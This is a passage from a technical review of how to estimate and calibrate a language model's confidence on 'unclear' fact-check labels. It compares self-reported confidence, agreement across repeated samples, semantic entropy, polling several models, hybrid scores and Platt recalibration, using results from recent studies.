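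Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice changed the ranking of the five methods they compared. Agreement sampling ranked first with straight lines (average area 0.808) and last with steps (0.683). Switching from lines to steps also moved a single self-reported number from second place to fourth, and the average of several from fourth to first. They argue that steps are correct, because a straight line credits a method with thresholds that it doesn't offer. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers filled the gaps before they can judge a claim that one method beats another.

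They also tried replacing each stated digit with an average of the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This increased the number of distinct confidence values on SST-2 from eight to 630, so a team had many more thresholds to choose from and could reach 98% accuracy by discarding only 28.1% of the answers. But the average AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

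### Why bunching survives training

Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models. The stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it clustered at high values for wrong answers too.

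They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers and a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't improve. After this training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their explanation is that a model can learn only from the numbers it actually states. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular value, u the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all the values that the model might state. The push that training gives to that value is

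π × (u − J).

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.5. Counting only the confidence penalty, the expected reward is −0.4525 for stating 0.95 and −0.25 for stating 0.5, so training should favor 0.5. If the model states the two values equally often, the push towards 0.5 is about 0.051. If it states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.002, or 25 times weaker, so the model tends to keep stating 0.95 even though 0.5 has the higher expected reward.

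Wang and colleagues also calculate what this costs. If the true chance of being right is p, and the model never states a number within δ of p, its expected Brier score is at least

p(1 − p) + δ².

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, that is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant 0.5. To fix this, they add a round of training on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning.

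### Which proposition did the model have in mind?

These studies prompt the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. That estimate is clear enough when the answer is "Paris", but when the answer is "unclear", it could refer to any of several propositions.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) includes a prompt in which a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, but not the black one. The model has to rate its confidence about whether the stamp is in the yellow case, from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). A low rating makes sense because the question calls for yes or no. If the model could also answer "the evidence doesn't settle it", the same evidence would justify a 5 for that answer. A claim-checker with an "unclear" label allows this third answer, so its designers have to specify which of the two ratings they want.

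Models may also treat "unclear" as a refusal to answer. On two sets of trivia questions, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports high confidence scores for wrong answers but scores near zero where the model attempted no answer. If that carries over to claim-checking, one model might report 0.85 for the bridge claim as its confidence in the label "unclear", while another reports 0.05 because it treats "unclear" as no answer. Both scores would describe the same state of the evidence, so an editor who compared them would draw the wrong conclusion.

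The newspaper can avoid much of this by writing the proposition into the prompt: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that a panel of careful editors with this evidence would also choose 'unclear'?" But clear wording doesn't guarantee that the number is accurate. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on increasingly murky images, and one version of the prompt told them to give a low number if the image was too unclear. Rewording the prompt raised or lowered the stated confidence of the two models whose numbers the researchers could read, but it never made confidence track accuracy.

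### When information is missing

Most results so far come from questions with one right answer, so applying them to "unclear" claims is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. A few experiments come closer to the "unclear" case by removing something the model needs to answer the question.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete form. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. This is far more often than in the experiments by Goloburda and colleagues, perhaps because "this chief" obviously refers to someone who isn't named.

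When the models did answer, their error rate rose from 39% on complete questions to 52% on incomplete ones, but their wording gave little sign of this. They used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all answers, the strength of the wording separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56. Only 6% of answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or whom the model assumed the question was about. These results are the closest evidence on the bus claim, whose writer left out the standard for "unreliable". But Sadi and colleagues studied the hedges that models use unprompted, and a model asked directly for a number might do better.

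Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for confidence as a number. In one test they added increasingly strong warnings that a patient's details might be incomplete, and confidence barely changed. The warnings removed no information and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence, although the researchers count the result as a failure.

In their other, more revealing test, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and the five models chose it only 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69 and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.86, while that of a small Llama model rose from 0.91 to about 0.97. The token probabilities for the Llama model's chosen options averaged only 0.28, so its stated confidence was far above its internal confidence. The test is weakened by the fact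 that the case descriptions remained complete, so a model that had worked out the right answer could fairly reject "insufficient information" as false.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) avoids that problem by using two different options. The model can choose "None of the other answers is correct" when the right answer is missing, and "There is not enough information to answer this question" when context is missing. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the appropriate option in 82 of 100 cases under one condition and 80 of 100 under the other. The prompt mentioned that such an option existed, which probably helped. These results suggest that a strong model can often recognize missing information, but they don't test the confidence it would report, because the model only chose a label.

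The available labels can also change a model's answers. *CLEAR* (2026) finds that models answering medical questions seldom choose "I don't know", yet adding that option makes nearly all of them behave less consistently. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, the extra option raised its rate of wrong choices by 7% on one medical test and lowered it by 6% on another. In the experiment with murky images, models abstained more often as their accuracy fell if the option to abstain named the reason, but some chose a plain "I don't know" much less often. A claim-checker might therefore do better with "the sources conflict" and "the wording is too vague" than with a single "unclear", though results from small image models are weak evidence for that.

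None of these experiments measures how well a stated number separates one "unclear" claim from another. Meyer and colleagues came close when they had a model write 100 claims about people's lives, each with a confidence. A second model judged the claims against Wikipedia, and the researchers corrected some of its verdicts by hand. The evidence supported 83 claims and contradicted 5. The other 12, which the newspaper's assistant would label "unclear", had too little evidence either way, and the researchers left them out of the scoring.

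### What "fairly certain" stands for

Phrases look more natural than percentages, but their meaning has to be measured. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, count how often a model is right when it uses a given phrase. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers, and 20 of them were right, so the phrase corresponded to about 65% accuracy.

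That figure holds only for similar questions. Across seven models, the average calibration error was about 8 percentage points when the researchers applied a phrase's figure to new questions from the same dataset, and about 18 points when they applied it to a different dataset. The numbers the models stated directly were off by about 17 points. This comparison favors phrases, because the researchers had used correct answers to work out what each phrase meant but had not adjusted the stated numbers. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed from one dataset to the next. More accurate models used phrases more consistently.

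A model might still use phrases consistently in its own way, with "likely" always marking the same degree of internal doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets, estimating internal confidence from how often repeated responses contradicted a statement. The confidence behind a phrase again shifted between datasets, and different phrases stood for nearly the same confidence. Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a stable order of confidence across datasets, but much of that stability came from statements without any hedge. Excluding those statements lowered the average rank correlation between datasets from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

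Readers may not interpret a model's expressions of confidence the way the model uses them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each, on a scale where "tossup" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. When they used these ratings to interpret models' phrases, the results predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Models also tend to use words such as "possible" to express much less doubt than people take them to mean. An editor who reads "possibly unclear" may therefore discount a label that the model is nearly sure of.

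### What self-reports get right

A model's stated confidence can work very well on well-posed questions. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures come from only nine and eight wrong answers respectively, so the true values could be a good deal lower. Confidence requested after the answer ranked Claude's answers slightly better, but it made DeepSeek underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.776 when 91% of its answers were right.

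Some apparent overconfidence also comes from faulty answer keys. DeepSeek's accuracy appeared to be 86% before Meyer and colleagues checked the supposed errors by hand, because the automatic scoring had rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. When a confident, correct answer is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident. Researchers who study unclear claims should expect this problem more often, since people often disagree about the right label.

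ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent test in *Confidence Bench*. They gave 15 frontier models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

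An accurate model can easily beat the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual score of 0.103 is better than that too, so its stated confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones. Part of this separation may reflect the mix of questions, because a model can do well by being sure of mathematics and unsure of facts it can't look up.

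Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation in every family tested, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of probabilities, so bunching isn't inevitable. But the newest models weren't always the best, since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. That result now calls for more caution, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse in their own tests. For the tuned Llama 3.1 70B, ECE was 0.11 with token probabilities and 0.41 with stated percentages. The comparison puts stated percentages at a disadvantage, because they can add up to more than 100% when given separately, while token probabilities for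 four options can't. Merdjanovska and colleagues, however, found stated numbers somewhat better calibrated than token probabilities for Qwen3-32B. Which method is better seems to depend on the model, the task and the score used.

Models also seem able to notice when the question is the problem. Goloburda and colleagues found that some models' self-reports could detect underspecified questions better than other measures did. ConfidenceBench includes 50 questions that nobody could answer without having been in the right place, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The stronger models recognized that they were guessing and tended to state 25% confidence.

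But their guesses were right far more than a quarter of the time, so some of the questions must have contained clues that the stated number didn't reflect. If a claim-checker does the same, its self-reports may help tell unclear claims from clear ones, but it may give the claims about the bridge, the buses and the stadium loan the same low number.

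## Measuring agreement across repeated answers

Agreement sampling estimates a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree, instead of asking the model how sure it is. Like a self-report, it works with commercial models, but it costs more. Ten answers for each of the newspaper's 250 unclear claims take 2,500 requests.

### Counting the votes

For the claim-checking assistant, the procedure has three steps:

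1. Send the model the claim and the evidence n times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Report the answer with the largest group. If that group contains f answers, the confidence is f/n.

If seven of ten answers are "unclear", two are "supported" and one is "contradicted", the assistant reports "unclear" with a confidence of 0.7.

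A setting called temperature controls the randomness of the sampled answers. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.6 for "unclear" and 0.4 for "supported". A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. The expected agreement rises although neither the model nor the evidence has changed. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sampled at 0.5 in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, while Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) sampled at 0.99 in *MAQA*, so an agreement of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing in both papers.

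### Grouping answers by meaning

Grouping repeated answers is trivial when the model can only choose among three labels, but harder when it answers in free text. For example, if the question is when the council approved the stadium loan, "On 3 March" and "The vote passed on March 3rd" should count as the same answer.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposes putting two answers in the same group only if a language model judges that each implies the other, an approach many later methods use. "On 3 March" implies "in March", but not the reverse, so these two answers go into separate groups. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the procedure, the software compares each new answer with the existing groups and starts a new group if none matches.

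The same method replaces the majority share with semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(k) ln p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of group k. The original version calculates p(k) from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group. If a commercial service hides those, designers can use each group's share of the votes. A 7–2–1 split then has an entropy of 0.80 and a 7–3 split has 0.61, although the majority share is 0.7 in both cases. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so the editors can't compare 0.80 with an observed frequency until someone has converted it into one.

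Grouping the answers introduces some error. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groups with those made by a human. Three automatic methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

### How much of the number is luck

Suppose a model is evenly split on a claim, so that over a very large number of requests it would answer "supported" half the time and "contradicted" half the time. Five answers can't split evenly, so the majority share is at least 0.6. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five answers, 20 give a 3–2 split, 10 give 4–1 and 2 give 5–0. The majority share is therefore 0.8 or more in 12 of 32 cases, or 37.5%, and its average is

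(20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0) / 32 ≈ 0.69.

If all 250 unclear claims were like this, about 94 of them would show a confidence of 0.8 or more by chance. More samples help, but slowly at first:

| Samples | Average majority share | Chance of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 10.9% |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.1% |

The average is too high because the procedure picks the majority answer after counting the votes. Cole and colleagues avoid this bias by first taking the model's answer at a temperature of 0, where it always chooses the most probable next word, and then counting how many of ten random samples match that answer. With the answer fixed in advance, the average share for the evenly split claim is 0.5. Individual results still have a standard deviation of 0.22 with five samples. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 samples per claim, or 25,000 requests for the whole category.

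Agreement scores based on few samples also bunch at a few values, just as self-reports do. With five samples and three labels, the majority share can only be 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

### Ten votes on two claims

Suppose the assistant collects ten answers on each of two claims. Claim A gets ten votes for "unclear", so its agreement is 1.0 and its entropy is 0. Claim B gets five votes for "supported" and five for "contradicted", so its agreement is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69.

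The 1.0 for claim A means that the model will very probably answer "unclear" again. It doesn't measure whether the claim is true, and it may not even show that a reference panel would choose "unclear". The model could easily vote "unclear" ten times on the stadium claim because the search missed the council's minutes every time, but a panel with the minutes would label the claim "supported".

Claim B's answers are tied. If the assistant turns ties into "unclear", it shows the editor a label that none of the ten answers gave, next to a 0.5 that measures agreement on a different label. "Unclear" may still be right. Answers about the bridge claim would split this way if five followed the traffic office and five followed the university. They would match claim A's pattern if the model weighed both sources in every answer. The same conflicting evidence can therefore give an agreement of 0.5 or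 1.0, depending on how the model handles it.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, report a real five–five split. They asked a model which energy transformations occur in a battery-operated flashlight. Five answers began with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The question has one right answer, and the answers split because the model had only partial knowledge of what a battery stores.

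In their other example, the answers disagreed for a different reason. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. The model knew the facts, but the question didn't specify a date. A reader can tell the two cases apart from the explanations in the answers, but counting votes discards those explanations.

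### Why agreement works, and when errors repeat

Agreement sampling relies on the consistency hypothesis, which in its most practical form says that a right answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than a wrong answer does. For example, a model that has learned a date will keep giving it, while one that hasn't will guess differently each time. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern to be common across eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries. The pattern is a difference between averages, though, so it allows many exceptions.

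On well-posed questions, the assumption holds well enough for agreement to beat self-reports. When Nan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.663 for stated confidence. On trivia-style search questions, the figures were 0.693 and 0.641, and agreement was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.140 against 0.455. The paper's comparison on a harder mathematics test is less reliable because the self-report figures for GPT-4o and a small Llama model are identical, which looks like a copying error.

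The assumption fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods can't detect these "stable but incorrect answers" because they measure whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct. The procedure above has this limitation, since none of its three steps checks a fact. But its score can still be useful if wrong answers usually differ from one another, and the results from Xiao and Nan suggest that they often do.

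The objection is stronger inside an "unclear" category. Ten answers about the stadium loan all depend on the same failed search and come from the same model, so anything the model has learned wrongly can affect all ten. Taking a hundred answers would estimate the model's behavior more precisely but add no evidence about the loan.

### Polling several models

One remedy is to ask different models, since their agreement is strong evidence if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three such models each choose the right one of two labels 80% of the time. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time. All three agree on 52% of claims, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time.

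If half of each model's errors are shared, all three models make the same mistake on 10% of claims, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more models of this kind cannot raise that above 90%. The accuracy of unanimous answers falls further, from 98.5% to 86.2%. An editor who treats agreement between three models as near-certainty would be wrong on about one such claim in seven, instead of one in 65.

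Different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

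Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but using different suppliers didn't solve the problem. One Google model and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. Tempting wrong options would also produce agreement, but they are a real problem for a claim-checker too.

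In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, though part of the gap may simply come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

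For the newspaper, polling several models can help with claims like the flashlight one, where one model lacks knowledge that others have. It can't help with the stadium loan if every model receives the same search results. In that case, the money would be better spent on a different search than on a different model.

### When only one answer is right

Drawing more samples reduces sampling noise, and using more varied models removes some shared errors. Tomov and colleagues ask what agreement would show if there were no sampling noise and the designers knew the model's distribution over answers, p, exactly. They measure the model's error by the epistemic part of total uncertainty, which is the distance between p and the true distribution p\*. If only one answer is right, that error is −ln p(right answer), so it depends only on the probability the model gives that answer.

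In this case, strong disagreement guarantees a minimum error. With two possible labels, an entropy of 0.61 or more means that neither label has a probability above 0.7. The error is therefore at least −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, whichever label is right.

Strong agreement comes with a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is 0.325 or less, one label has a probability of at least 0.9. If that label is right, the error is at most 0.11, and if it is wrong, the error is at least 2.30. The distribution doesn't show which of these is the case. But a model that often made errors as large as 2.30 would have a high average error, so a low average limits how often they can occur:

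P(small error | strong agreement) ≥ 1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) × P(strong agreement)).

Here L is the model's average error over all questions, and γ is the lowest probability the leading label can have, which is 0.9 in the example. If L is 0.2 and the model agrees with itself this strongly on 80% of questions, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.2 / (2.30 × 0.8), or about 0.89, so at least 89% of its answers to those questions are right.

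These two results explain why agreement does well on ordinary trivia tests and why that success may not carry over to the "unclear" category. The assistant puts its hardest claims there, so L is probably higher than on a trivia test. If L is 1 and nothing else changes, the guarantee falls from 89% to 46%, and if L is above about 1.84, there is no guarantee. This holds even for claims with a single right answer.

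### When several answers are right

When more than one answer is right, agreement is no longer linked to error. For example, if claim B's five–five split reflects the model's true probabilities, then p = (0.5, 0.5).

- If careful judges also split evenly, then p\* = (0.5, 0.5), and the model's error is zero.
- If a record settles the claim, then p\* = (1, 0), and the error is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69.

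The votes are the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that this can happen with any distribution p that the model gives over the answers. One possible true distribution matches p exactly, and another puts all its weight on the answer to which p gives the lowest probability. With K possible answers, the error in the second case is at least ln K. No formula that uses only p can tell the two cases apart, so majority share, entropy and anything else calculated from the votes can't either.

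Strong agreement between answers doesn't narrow the range of possible errors. If p = (0.9, 0.1), the error could be zero, if nine out of ten judges would choose the first label, or 2.30, if only the second label is right. The proof applies only to methods that use the distribution of answers alone. It doesn't rule out methods that use other information, such as the wording of the claim, the evidence or the answer to a clarifying question.

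Another line of work reaches a similar limit through a Bayesian definition of uncertainty. Across many models that fit the training data about equally well, the average uncertainty within each model counts as aleatoric, and the disagreement between models counts as epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that, under this definition, a single model's semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. On this view, a designer who uses one model's semantic entropy to find gaps in its knowledge is measuring aleatoric uncertainty, when those gaps are epistemic.

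The proof also applies to estimates of epistemic uncertainty that use several models. Suppose one model is certain that claim B is true and another is certain it is false. Their disagreement is as large as possible, which indicates maximum epistemic uncertainty. But if judges are evenly split on the claim, the models' average prediction of 50% is exactly right.

### Testing the theory on questions with several answers

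To check these results on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded them to ask for one answer. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both a keyword from the question and a possible answer, and had a model confirm that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a p\* of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The new datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

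The researchers tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and sampled 30 answers per question. Their score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger true error also has the higher estimated uncertainty. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
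| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

On MAQA\*, both methods performed close to chance. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of the scores were higher, indicating more uncertainty, where the true error was lower.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. Across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers, so their guesses scatter and their errors are large, while a large model knows several right answers, so scattered answers no longer indicate a large error. The newspaper therefore can't expect a stronger model to fix agreement sampling on claims with more than one defensible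 label.

On most questions, the instruction-tuned versions kept giving the same answer even when several were right, so their entropy fell to zero. Commercial assistants are also instruction-tuned. If they behave the same way, the editors may see a confidence of 1.0 next to most of the 250 claims.

These figures depend on the strict definition of error from the *Frozen* example, which penalizes a model for always naming Elsa even though she is a correct answer.

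### Two failures in opposite directions

Goloburda and colleagues score each answer as right or wrong, which is closer to what an editor wants to know. Their main measure, which they applied to all three versions of their questions, is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, they discard answers step by step, starting with the least confident, up to 75% of the total, and track the accuracy of the rest. They then divide the improvement over random discarding by the improvement that a perfect ranking would achieve, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

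| Method | One right answer | Several valid answers | Underspecified questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement ("Consistency") | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Self-reported certainty | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

These are averages over five models. "Consistency" is a specific method that measures how similar an answer is to the other samples. Self-reports did better than both agreement measures on well-posed questions, unlike in the tests by Nan and colleagues. But the performance of self-reports fell far more when several answers were valid.

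Agreement is too low when several answers are valid and too high when a question is underspecified. A model asked ten times whether the city's buses are unreliable might use punctuality as the standard each time and answer "contradicted" with an agreement of 1.0, so the claim would never reach the "unclear" list. Changing the threshold can't correct both errors. If a question asks for the name of any one of five councillors, agreement might be only about 0.2, and a threshold low enough to accept that answer would also accept almost everything else.

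The averages combine very different results from individual models. When several answers were valid, the agreement score fell from 0.682 to 0.290 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.395 to 0.237 for GPT-4.1. It hardly changed for the smallest Llama model and rose slightly for Qwen 2.5 14B. The two models with the largest drops were also the two most accurate, which fits the pattern Tomov and colleagues found across model sizes. However, the GPT-4.1 figures are less certain than they look, because the model gave only 28 wrong answers to the well-posed questions and 44 to those with several valid answers.

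The results for underspecified questions need more caution. Only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct, and none of the five models did either more than 3.5% of the time. But the prompt's instructions were to give only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages clarifying questions. A reasoning model, which the experiment didn't include, might notice the missing detail, or it might interpret the question differently each time, which would at least lower the agreement among its answers.

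### Why two earlier studies found sampling robust

Yang and colleagues got a much more favorable result with 2,042 questions that have several answers. They sampled five responses per question from five models and measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had an average AUROC of 78.7 on questions with one answer and 78.1 on questions with several, where guessing gives 50. Self-reported certainty scored 62.4 and 59.4, respectively.

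The likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues asked for all the answers at once. A model that knows which five councillors opposed the loan will list the same five names each time, so its responses agree. The complete list is in effect a single right answer, so the favorable case in the theory applies again. Their measure of correctness, the share of listed names that are right, also suits this task because it allows partial credit.

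Tomov and Goloburda both built test questions from this dataset, MAQA, but changed "name all" to "name one". That change alone makes a knowledgeable model's answers vary. The studies used different models and scores, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the form of the request matters a great deal. Results were mixed even with complete lists, and agreement on factual questions fell from 81.6 to 62.1 for one small Qwen model.

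Cole and colleagues tested Google's PaLM model on ambiguous questions and had it write an interpretation before answering. They found that counting repeated answers was the most reliable way to decide when the model should abstain, and that it beat other methods by more on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. Because this compares methods on the same questions, agreement can still do worse on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. In the results from Goloburda and colleagues, for example, agreement beats self-reports by 0.386 to 0.262 when several answers are valid, but both scores are lower than when only one is. Cole and colleagues also state that they don't address aleatoric uncertainty, which Tomov and colleagues focus on.

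Cole and colleagues tested whether their scores could identify the ambiguous questions. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) reports a similar result for three confidence scores based on repeated answers, all with an AUROC below 60. Agreement may therefore help an editor decide which of the assistant's answers to distrust, but it is a poor guide to whether she should search for more evidence or go back to the writer.

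The newspaper could use the more favorable set-up by asking the assistant to list every label that a respectable source would justify. If the model detects the conflict over the bridge, it should answer "supported and contradicted" each time, and claim B's five–five split would become ten matching answers. None of these studies tested that request on claims, and a model that misses one of the sources would still give the same answer each time.

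## Combining the two signals and correcting them with labelled data

Self-reports and agreement are both unreliable inside "unclear", but they don't always fail on the same claims. A model may answer "unclear" ten times out of ten and still state a confidence of only 0.4. The designers could combine the two numbers, or have a panel label some of the claims and use those labels to correct the numbers.

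### Averaging the two signals

The simplest hybrid score is a weighted average:

hybrid = λ × agreement + (1 − λ) × stated confidence.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested the combination with λ = 0.5 on three open-weight reasoning models and 17 sets of exam-style questions. When they used several answers, they averaged the stated confidence of the answers that matched the majority. The table gives the average AUROC, where guessing scores 50.

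| Subjects | Self-report, 1 answer | Self-report, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Hybrid, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| Science and engineering | 73.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

On average, scoring two answers with both signals worked better than scoring eight with either signal alone. For the newspaper's 250 unclear claims, that means 500 requests instead of 2,000. The result held in 14 of the 17 subjects, but not in law, where agreement over eight answers scored 66.8 and the hybrid scored 65.4. The choice of λ hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight.

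Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. With two answers, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so hundreds of questions share the same value until stated confidence separates them.

### When the errors coincide

Averaging works by letting errors cancel. Suppose the two signals are equally noisy, each with an error of variance σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance

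σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two equally noisy signals halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 10%, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't change. Del and colleagues similarly found that the hybrid gained most where the two signals ranked questions least alike, which was in mathematics and with few samples, and gained less as the rankings converged.

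Their questions all had one right answer. Inside "unclear", the two signals may well be wrong together. On the stadium loan, for example, the model can answer "unclear" every time and state a confidence of 0.9, so the signals average 0.95 even though both depend on the same failed search. Combining them is more promising for the bus claim, because a model that always assumes the same standard may still report doubt when asked about its label. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, finds only that combining sampling with stated confidence can help.

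Some hybrids do more than average the two signals. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called DiNCo, which adjusts the stated confidence in an answer for the confidence the model also states in incompatible answers, then combines the result with agreement. The adjustment addresses stated confidences that add up to far more than 100%. If the assistant gives 0.9 to "unclear", 0.6 to "supported" and 0.5 to "contradicted", a simple version divides 0.9 by the total of 2.0 and gets 0.45. Designers of these hybrids have more choices to make, such as how to put different signals on one scale and how to weight them, and labeled claims can help them decide.

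### Two ways to recalibrate a score

Recalibration fits a rule that turns a raw score into a probability. For the newspaper, a reference panel would label a sample of the "unclear" claims, and the rule would estimate the probability that the panel also chooses "unclear".

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where s is the raw score. The software picks the values of a and b that make the panel's actual labels most probable. With a = 10 and b = −8.5, for example, raw scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 become 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Two parameters don't require many labels, but the curve fits badly if the true relationship has another shape.

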